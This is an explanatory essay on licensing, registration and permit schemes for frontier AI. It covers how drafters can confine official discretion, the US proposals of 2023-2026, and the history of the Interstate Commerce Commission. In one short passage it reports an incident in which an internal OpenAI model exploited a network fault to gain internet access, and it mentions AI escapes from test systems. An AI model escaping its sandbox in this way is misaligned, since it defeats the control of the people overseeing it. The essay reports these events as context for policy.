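# Licensing and registration of advanced AI, and how to limit the administrative discretion they create

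## What registration, permits and licences are, and where officials have discretion

Governments control many risky activities by requiring people to deal with an official before they act. A drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine, and a builder needs a permit before work starts. Since about 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed similar requirements for advanced AI, meaning the general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that a few companies train at great expense. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines "frontier" models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It proposes that developers register and report so that regulators can see what they are doing, and it lists licensing as one of several ways to make developers follow safety standards. In the US Senate, Richard Blumenthal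 and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included a licence for advanced models.

All of these schemes give officials some discretion, which is the freedom to choose among lawful outcomes, including doing nothing. The amount of discretion depends partly on the type of scheme the legislature chooses, and probably more on how the drafters handle the details.

### The instruments

Registration is a duty to enter one's name and certain stated facts on an official list, and nobody has to approve the entry. A general permit is permission that an authority grants in advance to everyone who meets published conditions, so officials do most of their judging once, when they write the conditions. Notification is a duty to tell the authority before acting, after which the developer may go ahead unless the authority objects. A licence is official permission without which the activity is unlawful, and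 "permit" on its own means the same thing.

The table orders them by how much they usually leave to an official, from least to most.

| Instrument | What the developer does | If the official does nothing | What the official may choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Files its name and stated facts | The developer goes ahead | Whether the entry is complete; whether to pursue firms that never register |
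| General permit | Meets the published conditions | The developer goes ahead | What conditions to publish; whether a given firm meets them |
| Notification | Gives notice and sits out any waiting period | The developer goes ahead when the period ends | Whether to object, and on what ground |
| Licence | Applies and waits | The developer keeps waiting, unless the law supplies another outcome | Whether to grant, refuse, attach conditions or leave the file pending |

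If an overworked official never opens the file, an applicant who needs a licence cannot go ahead, whereas one who needs only a registration or a permit can.

A scheme's label is a poor guide to how it works. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body that then requires them to follow certain practices. Unless that body can also refuse permission, this is registration plus rules of conduct. A bill creates a licensing requirement if a clause makes an activity unlawful without official consent, whatever the clause's heading. The order in the table does not always hold. A notification scheme with a vague ground for objection and a waiting period that officials can extend gives them about as much discretion as a licence does, while a licence that they must issue to anyone who passes a listed test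 gives them very little. Developers also sometimes wait for official consent that no statute requires, which is known as de facto licensing.

### Chips, developers, models and training compute

Smith divides the making of a frontier model into assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and a legislature can require a licence at any of these stages. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another to offer the finished model to customers.

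Regulators have practical reasons to look at chips, developers and models. Advanced chips are physical objects kept by the thousand in large buildings, so officials can count them before any model exists. The developer has the staff, the money, the security practices and a legal address. The model has the capabilities that people worry about. A regime that applies only at release comes too late for some harms. Smith points out that a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre during training.

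Most proposals need a coverage threshold, the test that decides which models or developers a rule reaches, and the usual candidate is training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

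training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Regulators like this number because a developer can work it out before training begins. Dangerous capabilities show up only during or after training, and sometimes only after release. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Anderljung and colleagues offered it as an initial way to find the models that matter, and warned that better data and new algorithms can also produce top performance. They also conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use.

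### One model's passage through a licence

Suppose a company called Alder is building a model called Heron, and a statute forbids anyone to release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP without a licensing authority's consent. The statute requires the authority to refuse if release would pose an "unreasonable risk" to public safety.

Officials have discretion even when they apply a numerical threshold. Heron's main training run takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the statute's threshold. Alder then trains it further on specialised material, which adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold. If the statute does not mention later training, an official has to decide whether to count it. The same goes for abandoned runs and for the computing another model used to write practice problems for Heron.

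Alder then files the documents listed in the statute. As in many statutes, the list ends with any other information the authority may require, so an official can ask for a great deal. The official can also declare the file incomplete, which often matters more than the time limit for a decision, because that limit normally runs only from the date the file is complete.

Smith would make a deployment licence depend on proof that the developer has evaluated the model rigorously, that the model would behave safely, and that the developer has dealt with any problems the evaluations found. But he also writes that the science of AI evaluation is very much in its infancy, which makes such proof hard to provide. Where evaluations can't settle the matter, the official has to use judgment. The official must also decide whether to compare a world with Heron to a world without it or to the present world,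 in which rivals already sell similar models, and whether Alder must prove safety or the authority must show danger, so two careful officials could read the same file and disagree.

How long the process takes depends on the deadline and on the default rule, which determines whether an application is approved, refused or left pending if the authority misses the deadline. If the statute contains neither, an official can in effect refuse Heron by leaving its application undecided, without ever signing a refusal.

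Approval will probably come with conditions. Smith suggests secure facilities, controls on access to the model, red-teaming (experts try to make the model misbehave) and monitoring of users' questions and the model's answers. These are sensible, but a power to attach whatever conditions seem "appropriate" also lets an official demand things that the test for refusing approval would never have supported. Alder is in a weak position to argue because its finished model is earning nothing.

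A licensing statute has to let the authority reopen its decision if it follows Anderljung and colleagues, who want developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information emerges. Someone must then judge what counts as new and significant, and whether to warn Alder, tighten the conditions or suspend the licence. These measures work only while Alder runs Heron on computers it controls. Once a developer publishes a model in full, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone can copy or modify it, and those copies remain in use even if the authority withdraws the licence.

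Depending on the statute, Alder may appeal to a more senior official, an independent tribunal or a court. The body that hears the appeal may make a new decision or consider only whether the original one was reasonable. The first official can still influence the outcome somewhat by choosing which reasons to record, since sparse reasons are hard to challenge unless the law requires fuller ones. Alder may also prefer not to appeal because the same people will handle its next application.

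Smith's article covers stages, conditions and possible agencies in detail, but not deadlines or appeals. It calls for a regulator that can react to surprises in a "bold and flexible manner". Giving the regulator that discretion is reasonable because the technology moves quickly, but it makes deadlines and appeals more important.

### Rules and standards

Heron's statute contains both a rule, "above 10^26 FLOP", and a standard, "unreasonable risk". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by whether a law gets its content before people act, as a rule does, or afterwards, when somebody applies it to what they did, as with a standard. Both this paper and his *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) treat that timing as separate from how detailed a law is. A rule can be simple or detailed, and so can the reasoning under a standard.

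Rules can cover harmless cases and miss dangerous ones. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers a huge model that turns out to be harmless, and misses a smaller one that better data made dangerous. It also misses narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, which may need little computing power. The mismatch tends to grow as methods improve, unless someone revises the threshold. If the legislature lets the agency do that, developers still have a fixed rule to follow, but officials gain discretion over where to set it.

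A standard can in principle fit every case, since the decision-maker sees the facts first, but nobody knows beforehand what it requires. Under a licence, an official decides what "unreasonable risk" means before the model is released, which is good for the public, but after Alder has paid to train it. A cautious developer will over-prepare or drop the project, and a bold one will gamble on approval. An official can also use the vagueness of "unreasonable" to help a favoured developer or punish a disliked one.

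Kaplow compares rules and standards mainly by the effort they require. A rule takes more effort to write than a standard, because the government must work out the answer in advance, but less to use, because the people affected don't have to work it out for themselves. Rules therefore save the most effort where the same situation comes up thousands of times, as with speed limits. Only a few companies train frontier models, so this argument for rules is weaker for AI licensing than for most permits. The case for rules here has to rest more on predictability and on the risk that officials will favour some companies over others.

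### Davis on confining, structuring and checking

The standard work on the problem is *Discretionary Justice* (1969) by Kenneth Culp Davis, an administrative lawyer at the University of Chicago. Lawyers had usually defined discretion as legal authority for an official to act on his own judgment. Davis based his definition on practice, and held that an official has discretion whenever the "effective limits" on his power leave him free to choose. Silkenat, writing about American prosecutors, thought this might describe their real power more accurately. The definition includes choices that no statute granted but that nobody prevents. It also includes inaction, and Davis worried a good deal about selective enforcement. "The power to be lenient is the power to discriminate", he wrote. The authority would therefore be exercising discretion if it knowingly took no action when a rival of Alder's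 released a model without a licence.

Davis wanted to remove unnecessary discretion and to control the rest by confining, structuring and checking it. Confining means keeping the power within set boundaries, mainly by making rules. Structuring means controlling how officials use the power inside those boundaries, mainly by publishing policies, findings and reasons. Checking means having someone else supervise and review the decision. For Heron, a closed list of grounds for refusal would confine the authority. Publishing its evaluation criteria in advance and giving written reasons would structure its decision, and an appeal would check it. Davis wanted the optimum amount of each control for each power in its own circumstances, rather than as much as possible.

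Remington, who reviewed the book in 1969, illustrated the need for structure with a street dance. That spring the police in Madison, Wisconsin, let students hold one dance and later tried to stop another, citing a city ordinance. A three-day riot followed. The police said they had allowed the first dance because they were short of officers, which did not convince students who knew that the city closed streets in richer districts for block parties. It never became clear whether the inspector on the scene, the chief or the mayor had made the decision, or whether anyone had. Remington could not prove what caused the riot, but he suspected that the way the decision was made was a large part of the cause. Davis preferred legislatures to answer the major questions precisely, but Remington thought that they often write broadly on purpose and expect officials to use common sense.

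The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) criticised the book more harshly, objecting that Davis never explained how to find the optimum and offered no before-and-after evidence that his remedies reduce injustice. More rules may even increase discretion, since an official with many rules can choose which one to apply. Reiss guessed that openness is the best safeguard but also the easiest to subvert, as when a judge moves the real discussion from the courtroom into chambers. AI licensing is vulnerable to this because Davis allowed secrecy where there were overriding reasons for it, and there will often be such a reason to keep a file secret if it covers whether a model can help to build a biological weapon.

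Reiss noticed another limit, which is that Davis covered only justice for individual parties and left out policy that affects whole groups. There are so few frontier developers that a decision about Heron would be both an individual ruling and group policy, because every competitor would read it as the authority's policy. Davis's three headings are still a good checklist for a drafter, but they don't specify how tight the controls should be.

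*Understanding Discretion*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis on prosecutors, treats discretion as the act of reaching a reasoned decision and rejects the idea that it is an area of freedom within set limits. On that view, an official who gives no reasons has not exercised discretion properly, and a duty to give them is part of the power itself.

### How a US agency gets and uses its power

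A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. A 1928 Supreme Court decision requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this is a weak limit in practice. Coglianese (2019) includes a remark from a 1986 case that the Court had not used this requirement to strike down a statute in fifty years. Congress could very likely enact "unreasonable risk" without narrowing it, so drafters who want a tighter standard have to write it into the statute.

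The agency usually fills in the detail by making rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule with an explanation. Executive agencies must also send an analysis of costs and benefits to OIRA, a White House office, as Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* explains. *Articulation of Agency Policies* (1971), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, notes that the requirements for public notice and comment do not apply to interpretative rules or general statements of policy. An authority that explained "unreasonable risk" only in a policy statement could therefore change its explanation without taking public comments.

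Courts can set aside a decision that is arbitrary, abuses discretion or skips a required procedure. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have interpreted statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Courts are much less willing to review a failure to act. Havighurst, in his *Foreword* (1972) to a symposium on Davis's ideas, saw signs that this was changing, among them a ruling that made the Agriculture Department explain why it had not moved toward a broad ban on the pesticide DDT. But since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Alder could therefore sue over a refusal, but would have little hope of forcing the authority to act against an unlicensed rival.

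## Deciding whether advanced AI needs a licence

A legislature should decide whether a licence is needed before it drafts the details, because requiring none avoids most of the difficulties in Alder's case. Few people in the American debate want no oversight. The disagreement is mostly about whether a developer should have to wait for an official's consent, or whether the government can protect the public by collecting information, setting rules and punishing companies that break them.

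### The case for requiring permission

Fines and lawsuits come after the harm. Anderljung and colleagues offered licensing as a way to prevent it, and pointed out that governments already require permission in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Under their proposal, a developer would get and keep a licence to deploy a model by showing that it followed a set of safety standards. They thought a licence to develop a model might be needed too, because the model could be stolen during training and because some developers will use a model internally without releasing it. They cited as precedents US rules that require a special certificate before anyone tests an experimental aircraft, and that require most people who keep certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

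"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation look inadequate. Later advocates of licensing often leave out this limit. According to the paper, licensing the models available in 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have needed the licences, though not every author endorsed every claim. These employees knew the technology well, but established companies can also gain from rules that newcomers struggle to meet. The paper acknowledges this and asks governments to counteract it.

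An opinion writer for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argued in October 2026 that AI companies should need a federal licence to sell shares to the public. In the writer's view, the law lets shareholders lose no more than they invested on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will take care of the harm their company does to others. Insurers or a compensation fund can pay the victims when a chemical plant explodes, but the writer argued that nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves warn about, so the government has to act beforehand. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment and give the government a power to pause training that no contract could override.

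Advocates add that without a regulator, the company selling a model judges whether it is safe enough to release. The same writer cites reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. A company with bills like that has a strong reason to keep releasing models, whatever its safety staff advise. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories with safeguards for each, while AI developers write their own categories and choose their own safeguards.

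These are good arguments for public rules that apply before harm occurs, but a licence is only one way to apply such rules. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders making the same complaint that companies cannot be trusted to set the rules for their own products. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but not a licence. Under a scheme like theirs, a developer could release a model after an audit and be held responsible later for any breach. The extra wait for a licence is justified only if the official is likely to catch something that the standards and the auditor would miss.

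A court could also have the power to halt a model. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk, as Truthout reported in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Unlike a licensing system, this would leave the model on the market unless the government proved its case. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, and it offers little protection if the danger appears only after release.

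Opponents of licensing also object that careless developers abroad will overtake careful ones at home. The Common Dreams writer replies that treaties and monitoring can solve this, since a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. But the writer also reports that President Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI in September 2026, apart from a channel for reporting incidents. For now, a US licence would bind only developers and sellers subject to US law.

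### The calls of 2023 and 2026

The best-known call for a licensing agency came in Congress from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, a company the agency would regulate. When a senator asked him on May 16, 2023 what rules he would make, Altman said he would form an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the licence away from developers that broke safety standards, as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested only that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements", without choosing between them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he thought capability thresholds would work better than other kinds, and one of his examples was whether a model could help to create new biological agents. Senator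 Lindsey Graham wanted only certified programs to operate.

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework that September. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, holds the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. This scope is far wider than the limit set by Anderljung and colleagues. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, but stated no grounds for refusing a licence and no deadline. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that licensing AI developers would first require defining the key elements. Blumenthal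 hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

By late 2026, proposals ranged from stricter than a licence to looser. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Senator Maria Cantwell called for enforceable federal standards and continuous independent testing (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that Altman praised that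 idea, but the paper itself calls for a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

### Registering models

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made the main early proposal for registration, a lighter duty than licensing, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that governments could not regulate sensibly because they did not know who was building what. Officials knew only what companies chose to tell them, and companies could only guess at what their competitors had.

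The registry proposed by Hadfield and colleagues would cover models near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data files. A secure office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the registry. Unlike the EU's draft AI Act at the time, the scheme would keep the details from the public and would not necessarily add other duties. Hadfield and colleagues expected officials to gain expertise by running the registry, and called it a foundation for licensing if that later proved necessary. Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, had advised OpenAI since 2018 and also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the article.

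The register that Hadfield and colleagues propose would give officials a power equivalent to revoking a licence. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, and an inadequate or deceptive disclosure would lead at least to removal from the register. An official who judged a filing inadequate could therefore take a model off the market and force every business that relied on it to stop using it. A drafter who wants only a register can avoid creating this power by fining the developer for a bad filing and leaving the model legal to deploy and use.

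McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues developed the idea further in *AI Model Registries* (2024), proposing that developers report a qualifying model before deploying it publicly. Early reporting would give officials time to examine the model, but if they objected to it, they would still need another law to stop its deployment.

### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose attaching legal duties to large companies instead of to individual models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ramakrishnan is a Yale law professor, and Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

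Another weakness of training compute as a measure is that it leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, and models that reason at length before they answer do better with more of it. OpenAI released one such model, o1, in September 2024, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train.

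Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might guard an important algorithm badly, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A manufacturer can seldom make a drug more dangerous once it has shipped, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight.

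*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a network fault to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused some training. It had not released the model, so a licence that applied only at release would not have helped.

A company might evade a $1 billion spending threshold by splitting into subsidiaries that each spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller firms, and that strict rules on possessing models with those capabilities would threaten personal liberty.

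The paper's proposal specifies who has duties but not what those duties are. Its examples range from disclosure to the site licences and continuous inspections used in the nuclear industry, and of these it endorses only some form of transparency. A legislature could accept the whole argument and still require a licence, provided that it licensed the company, much as it charters a bank. The argument is a stronger objection to licensing each model. Developers adjust and combine their models all the time, so an official would have to keep deciding whether the result was a new model that needed a new licence.

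### Capture, politics, delay and speech

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in a 2026 commentary that a power to decide when a model is safe enough to release will probably lead to regulatory capture, political interference and legal uncertainty. Capture means that the regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, often because they have most of the expertise. Officials could also order extra reviews for a company that the administration dislikes, which would hurt its employees and investors. Cato's commentators think retaliation is especially likely with AI because people use it to create expressive content. An official who controls a chatbot's release could press its maker about what it will write.

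Delays in licensing can reduce safety as well as cost money. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulation could burden research on making AI reliable, and so worsen the problem it was meant to solve. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that defending hospitals, power grids and other critical systems will require wide use of frontier models, which a slow licensing office would hold back. Critics also say that permit powers grow once they exist, a claim that can be checked against the history of other permit systems.

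Some practical measures can reduce regulatory capture, though none is a complete solution. Anderljung and colleagues suggested making former regulators wait before working for the companies they regulated, rotating staff, using independent experts, and including a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. Replacing the licensing office with private auditors would not remove the risk of capture. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage securities got top ratings. Anthropic's draft bill might repeat this arrangement, since Truthout reports that AI companies could end up paying the evaluators' salaries.

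Political interference is a harder objection to answer, but it also happens without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Cato's commentators called the result worse than a formal licensing process, because a process set by Congress would at least have required technical grounds, public reasons and a chance to appeal. They still oppose FDA-style approval, but they want Congress to pass a narrow statute that covers only significant risks and puts checks on the regulators. Their criticism is therefore partly a case for legislation. However, unless Congress also restricted older powers such as export controls, officials would keep them alongside any new licensing powers.

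How much licensing might threaten speech depends a good deal on the grounds for refusing a licence. An official who may refuse any "harmful" model has plenty of leverage over the political content of its output, but has little if the only ground for refusal is that the model gives real help with building a weapon.

### Voluntary testing

The White House has defended voluntary testing. According to Cato, the president's executive order on frontier AI describes its evaluations as voluntary and states that they should not be read as a licensing regime. In his own explanations, Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Truthout reported. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a set of non-binding commitments at the White House.

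The case for voluntary testing is stronger than those posts suggest. Companies can open their systems to testers without waiting for Congress, and the testers can change their methods whenever the models change. Lorica notes that Anthropic has given researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access like that of its own employees. If the law had required access, Anthropic might have given only as much as its lawyers thought necessary.

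A voluntary scheme depends on companies' goodwill, and the companies least willing to take part may be the ones that most need testing. It is also unclear how voluntary the federal scheme is. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and points out that, as of October, the administration had not published its framework or made clear which models it covered. A developer that cannot read the rules, and has seen what happened to Anthropic, will probably wait for a sign that the government approves before it releases anything. It then faces most of the delay that a licence would cause, but gets no decision it could appeal.

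### When a licence does better than liability, disclosure and audit

A licence is worth the delay it causes if the possible harm is large and irreversible, a test can predict that harm, and an authority is competent to run the test. If any of these conditions is not met, one of the less burdensome instruments will usually work as well or better.

The size of the harm matters because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion, roughly the value reported for Anthropic ahead of its planned share offering, considers a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss from lawsuits is at most $20 billion. Liability would therefore make it account for at most a fifth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap, but Lorica doubts that insurers can price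 risks that are hard to measure and have little history. Disclosure helps only when somebody can act on the information before the harm occurs.

In late 2026 the evidence for harm on this scale is serious but indirect. The Common Dreams article cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic knows its models well, but companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus. This year's incidents have mostly been break-ins and escapes from test systems, and people could repair the damage. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who have spent their careers on environmental risk and claim no expertise in AI, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping measures, but accepts that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with these tools.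 The condition is probably easiest to satisfy for models that could help to make a biological weapon, because nobody can undo an epidemic.

The quality of the test decides whether a licence does anything that a ban would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the models submitted are dangerous, and that the test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models the authority would refuse four dangerous ones and nine or ten safe ones, and one dangerous model would get through. Let H be the harm a dangerous model would do and C the cost of blocking a safe one. The refusals do more good than harm if

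0.05 × 0.80 × H > 0.95 × 0.10 × C

which means that H must be more than about 2.4 times C. If audits and the threat of lawsuits would have stopped half of those dangerous releases anyway, H must be about 4.8 times C. When the harm is catastrophic, even a poor test passes easily. But a test that flagged safe and dangerous models equally often would pass too, once H was more than 19 times C, and by then the same sum would justify blocking every model. A licence makes sense only if the test can tell the models apart.

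The United States seems furthest from meeting this condition. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wanted standardised evaluations that relied little on the evaluator's judgment and strongly indicated whether a model was dangerous. They wrote that existing methods lacked many of these qualities. Three years later Lorica still asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough to help build its successor. Cato's commentators complain that nobody knew what had made Anthropic's Claude Fable too dangerous to release or what would make it safe. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but whether harm follows also depends on who uses the model, what they could already do without it and how good the defences are.

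Some requirements depend much less on predicting what a model will do. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the government can constrain the development process in ways that others can verify and independently audit. For example, an inspector can check whether a company has cut its training systems off from the live internet, or whether it controls who can copy a model. A licence that depends on security is therefore easier to justify today than one that depends on an official's finding that a model is safe.

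The United States does not yet have an authority that is clearly competent to decide which AI systems need a licence. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, under the former US attorney Jay Clayton, has a remit to plan responses to threats. Examining licence applications is a different job. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have NIST, the federal standards institute, work with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to publish hazard levels within six months. Those bodies have much of the relevant knowledge, but six months looks optimistic for agreeing on measurements that researchers have not settled.

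Congress can acquire expertise more easily than a reliable test. Hadfield and colleagues' registry would help build that expertise, because officials would learn about the models by handling the filings. Even a legislature that expects to license later could sensibly start with a registry. Its weakness is that officials would have no power to stop a catastrophic model that arrived while they were still learning, even though they would have its details on file.

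## How permit systems have grown, and what has shrunk them

Hadfield and colleagues called their registry a foundation for licensing, in case licensing proved necessary later. Critics of permit systems fear that path, in which a legislature creates a modest duty and decades later officials decide who may enter an industry. Regulation of American railways, trucks and airlines roughly followed this path before Congress took most of the powers back, so its history shows how such powers grow and how they end.

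Legislators cause some of the growth in permit systems by passing laws that bring more industries under an agency or strengthen its powers. Officials cause the rest under existing law, where they can interpret a legal test strictly, add conditions or leave applications undecided. Careful drafting restrains officials, but it cannot stop a later Congress from widening the law.

### Four explanations of growth

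The economic historian Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), attributes the growth of government to crises. In a war or a depression the public demands action, and the government quickly takes on new powers. It gives up only some of them when the emergency fades, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. Higgs calls this the ratchet effect. According to Econlib's *Government Growth*, the remaining powers last because they have become part of statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. It gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which are left over from the Second World War. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* adds that opportunists inside and outside government drive each phase of the process.

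The economist Tyler Cowen objected, in a passage Econlib reprints, that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. This is a good argument against crises being the main cause of big government, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that particular powers outlive the emergencies that produced them.

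George Stigler (1971), an economist at the University of Chicago, explained regulation by looking at what regulated firms gain from it. One of the most valuable things a government can do for an industry, and that firms can't do for themselves, is keep newcomers out. The existing firms are few and each gains a lot from protection, so they organise and reward the politicians who provide it, while their customers each lose a little and mostly don't notice. A protected industry then has a reason to ask for regulation of substitutes too, because any left unregulated will take its business.

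ProMarket points out that Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of evidence, and that much of the regulation he was explaining disappeared within about a decade of his article. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* discusses a more favourable explanation of the same growth, by Andrei Shleifer and his co-authors. They think regulation spread in the twentieth century because it was an efficient way to control business. In their account, large companies had become able to outspend or corrupt the courts, so private lawsuits no longer restrained them.

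In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of American drug regulation, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces an agency's power largely to its reputation. When an agency averts a disaster, or people believe that it did, doctors, legislators and judges come to trust it. Congress then gives it stronger powers, courts look less closely at its decisions, and companies that will need its approval again go along with wishes that no statute backs. Some of this is healthy, since a competent agency ought to get more deference than an incompetent one. The process can also reverse if the agency loses its reputation.

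The last explanation concerns blame. When an official approves something that kills people, there are victims, hearings and a signature on a form. When an official wrongly refuses, the people who would have benefited usually never find out. The effect on decisions can be large. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, with H and C again the harm it would do and the cost of blocking a safe one. Refusal is the right choice when

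p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is nine times C, the official should refuse any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. But if the official takes the full blame for a bad approval and only a tenth of the blame for a bad refusal, the official will weigh C/10 instead of C and refuse any model with more than about a 1.1 percent chance. In practice, the official seldom refuses outright and instead asks for another test. After each public failure, the agency also adds a requirement that nobody will get credit for removing. Blame therefore explains longer and more cautious reviews better than it explains an agency's spread into new industries.

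### The Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887 to 1995

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) after public outrage at what railways charged for freight. The Federal Lawyer (2015) describes it as the first independent regulatory agency in the United States. The 1887 Act made railways publish their rates and keep them reasonable, and five commissioners heard complaints. The commission did not license anyone at first, so a company could build a railway without its consent. Its power over rates was also weak, because the Supreme Court held in 1897 that it could not set them. Congress gave it that power in 1906.

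Congress first required permission to enter the railway business in 1920, 33 years after the first Act, as a result of the First World War. The federal government had taken over the railways during the war and had spent about $1.5 billion on subsidies by the end of it. Congress wanted the companies to be profitable when it handed them back. Econlib's *Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* recounts that the Transportation Act of 1920 gave the ICC complete authority over entry, abandonment of lines, mergers, minimum rates and the issue of new securities, and required it to set rates that would give the railways a "fair rate of return". The commission, which Congress had founded to protect customers from railways that charged too much, was now also supposed to keep railways from charging too little.

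Higgs's ratchet explains 1920 well, but Stigler's theory better explains what followed. Trucks were taking freight from the railways, which wanted Congress to regulate their new rivals. In 1935, during the Depression, Congress required interstate trucking firms and bus lines to get certificates from the ICC too. By 1940 the commission covered all interstate surface carriers, according to Ballotpedia's *Interstate Commerce Commission*. Lehman and Phelps, in *Interstate Commerce Commission*, list trains, trucks, buses, water carriers, freight forwarders and pipelines among its subjects, and note that the commission grew from five members to eleven. The truckers gained from this protection, and Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, estimated that one class of regulated trucking firms made excess returns of around 15 percent of revenue, including what went to their workers.

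In this case, most of the growth came from new legislation. Better limits on the commissioners' discretion in 1887 would have made little difference, since Congress itself passed the laws of 1906, 1920 and 1935. Similarly, a tightly drafted AI registry could still become a licensing office if the legislature later expanded its powers.

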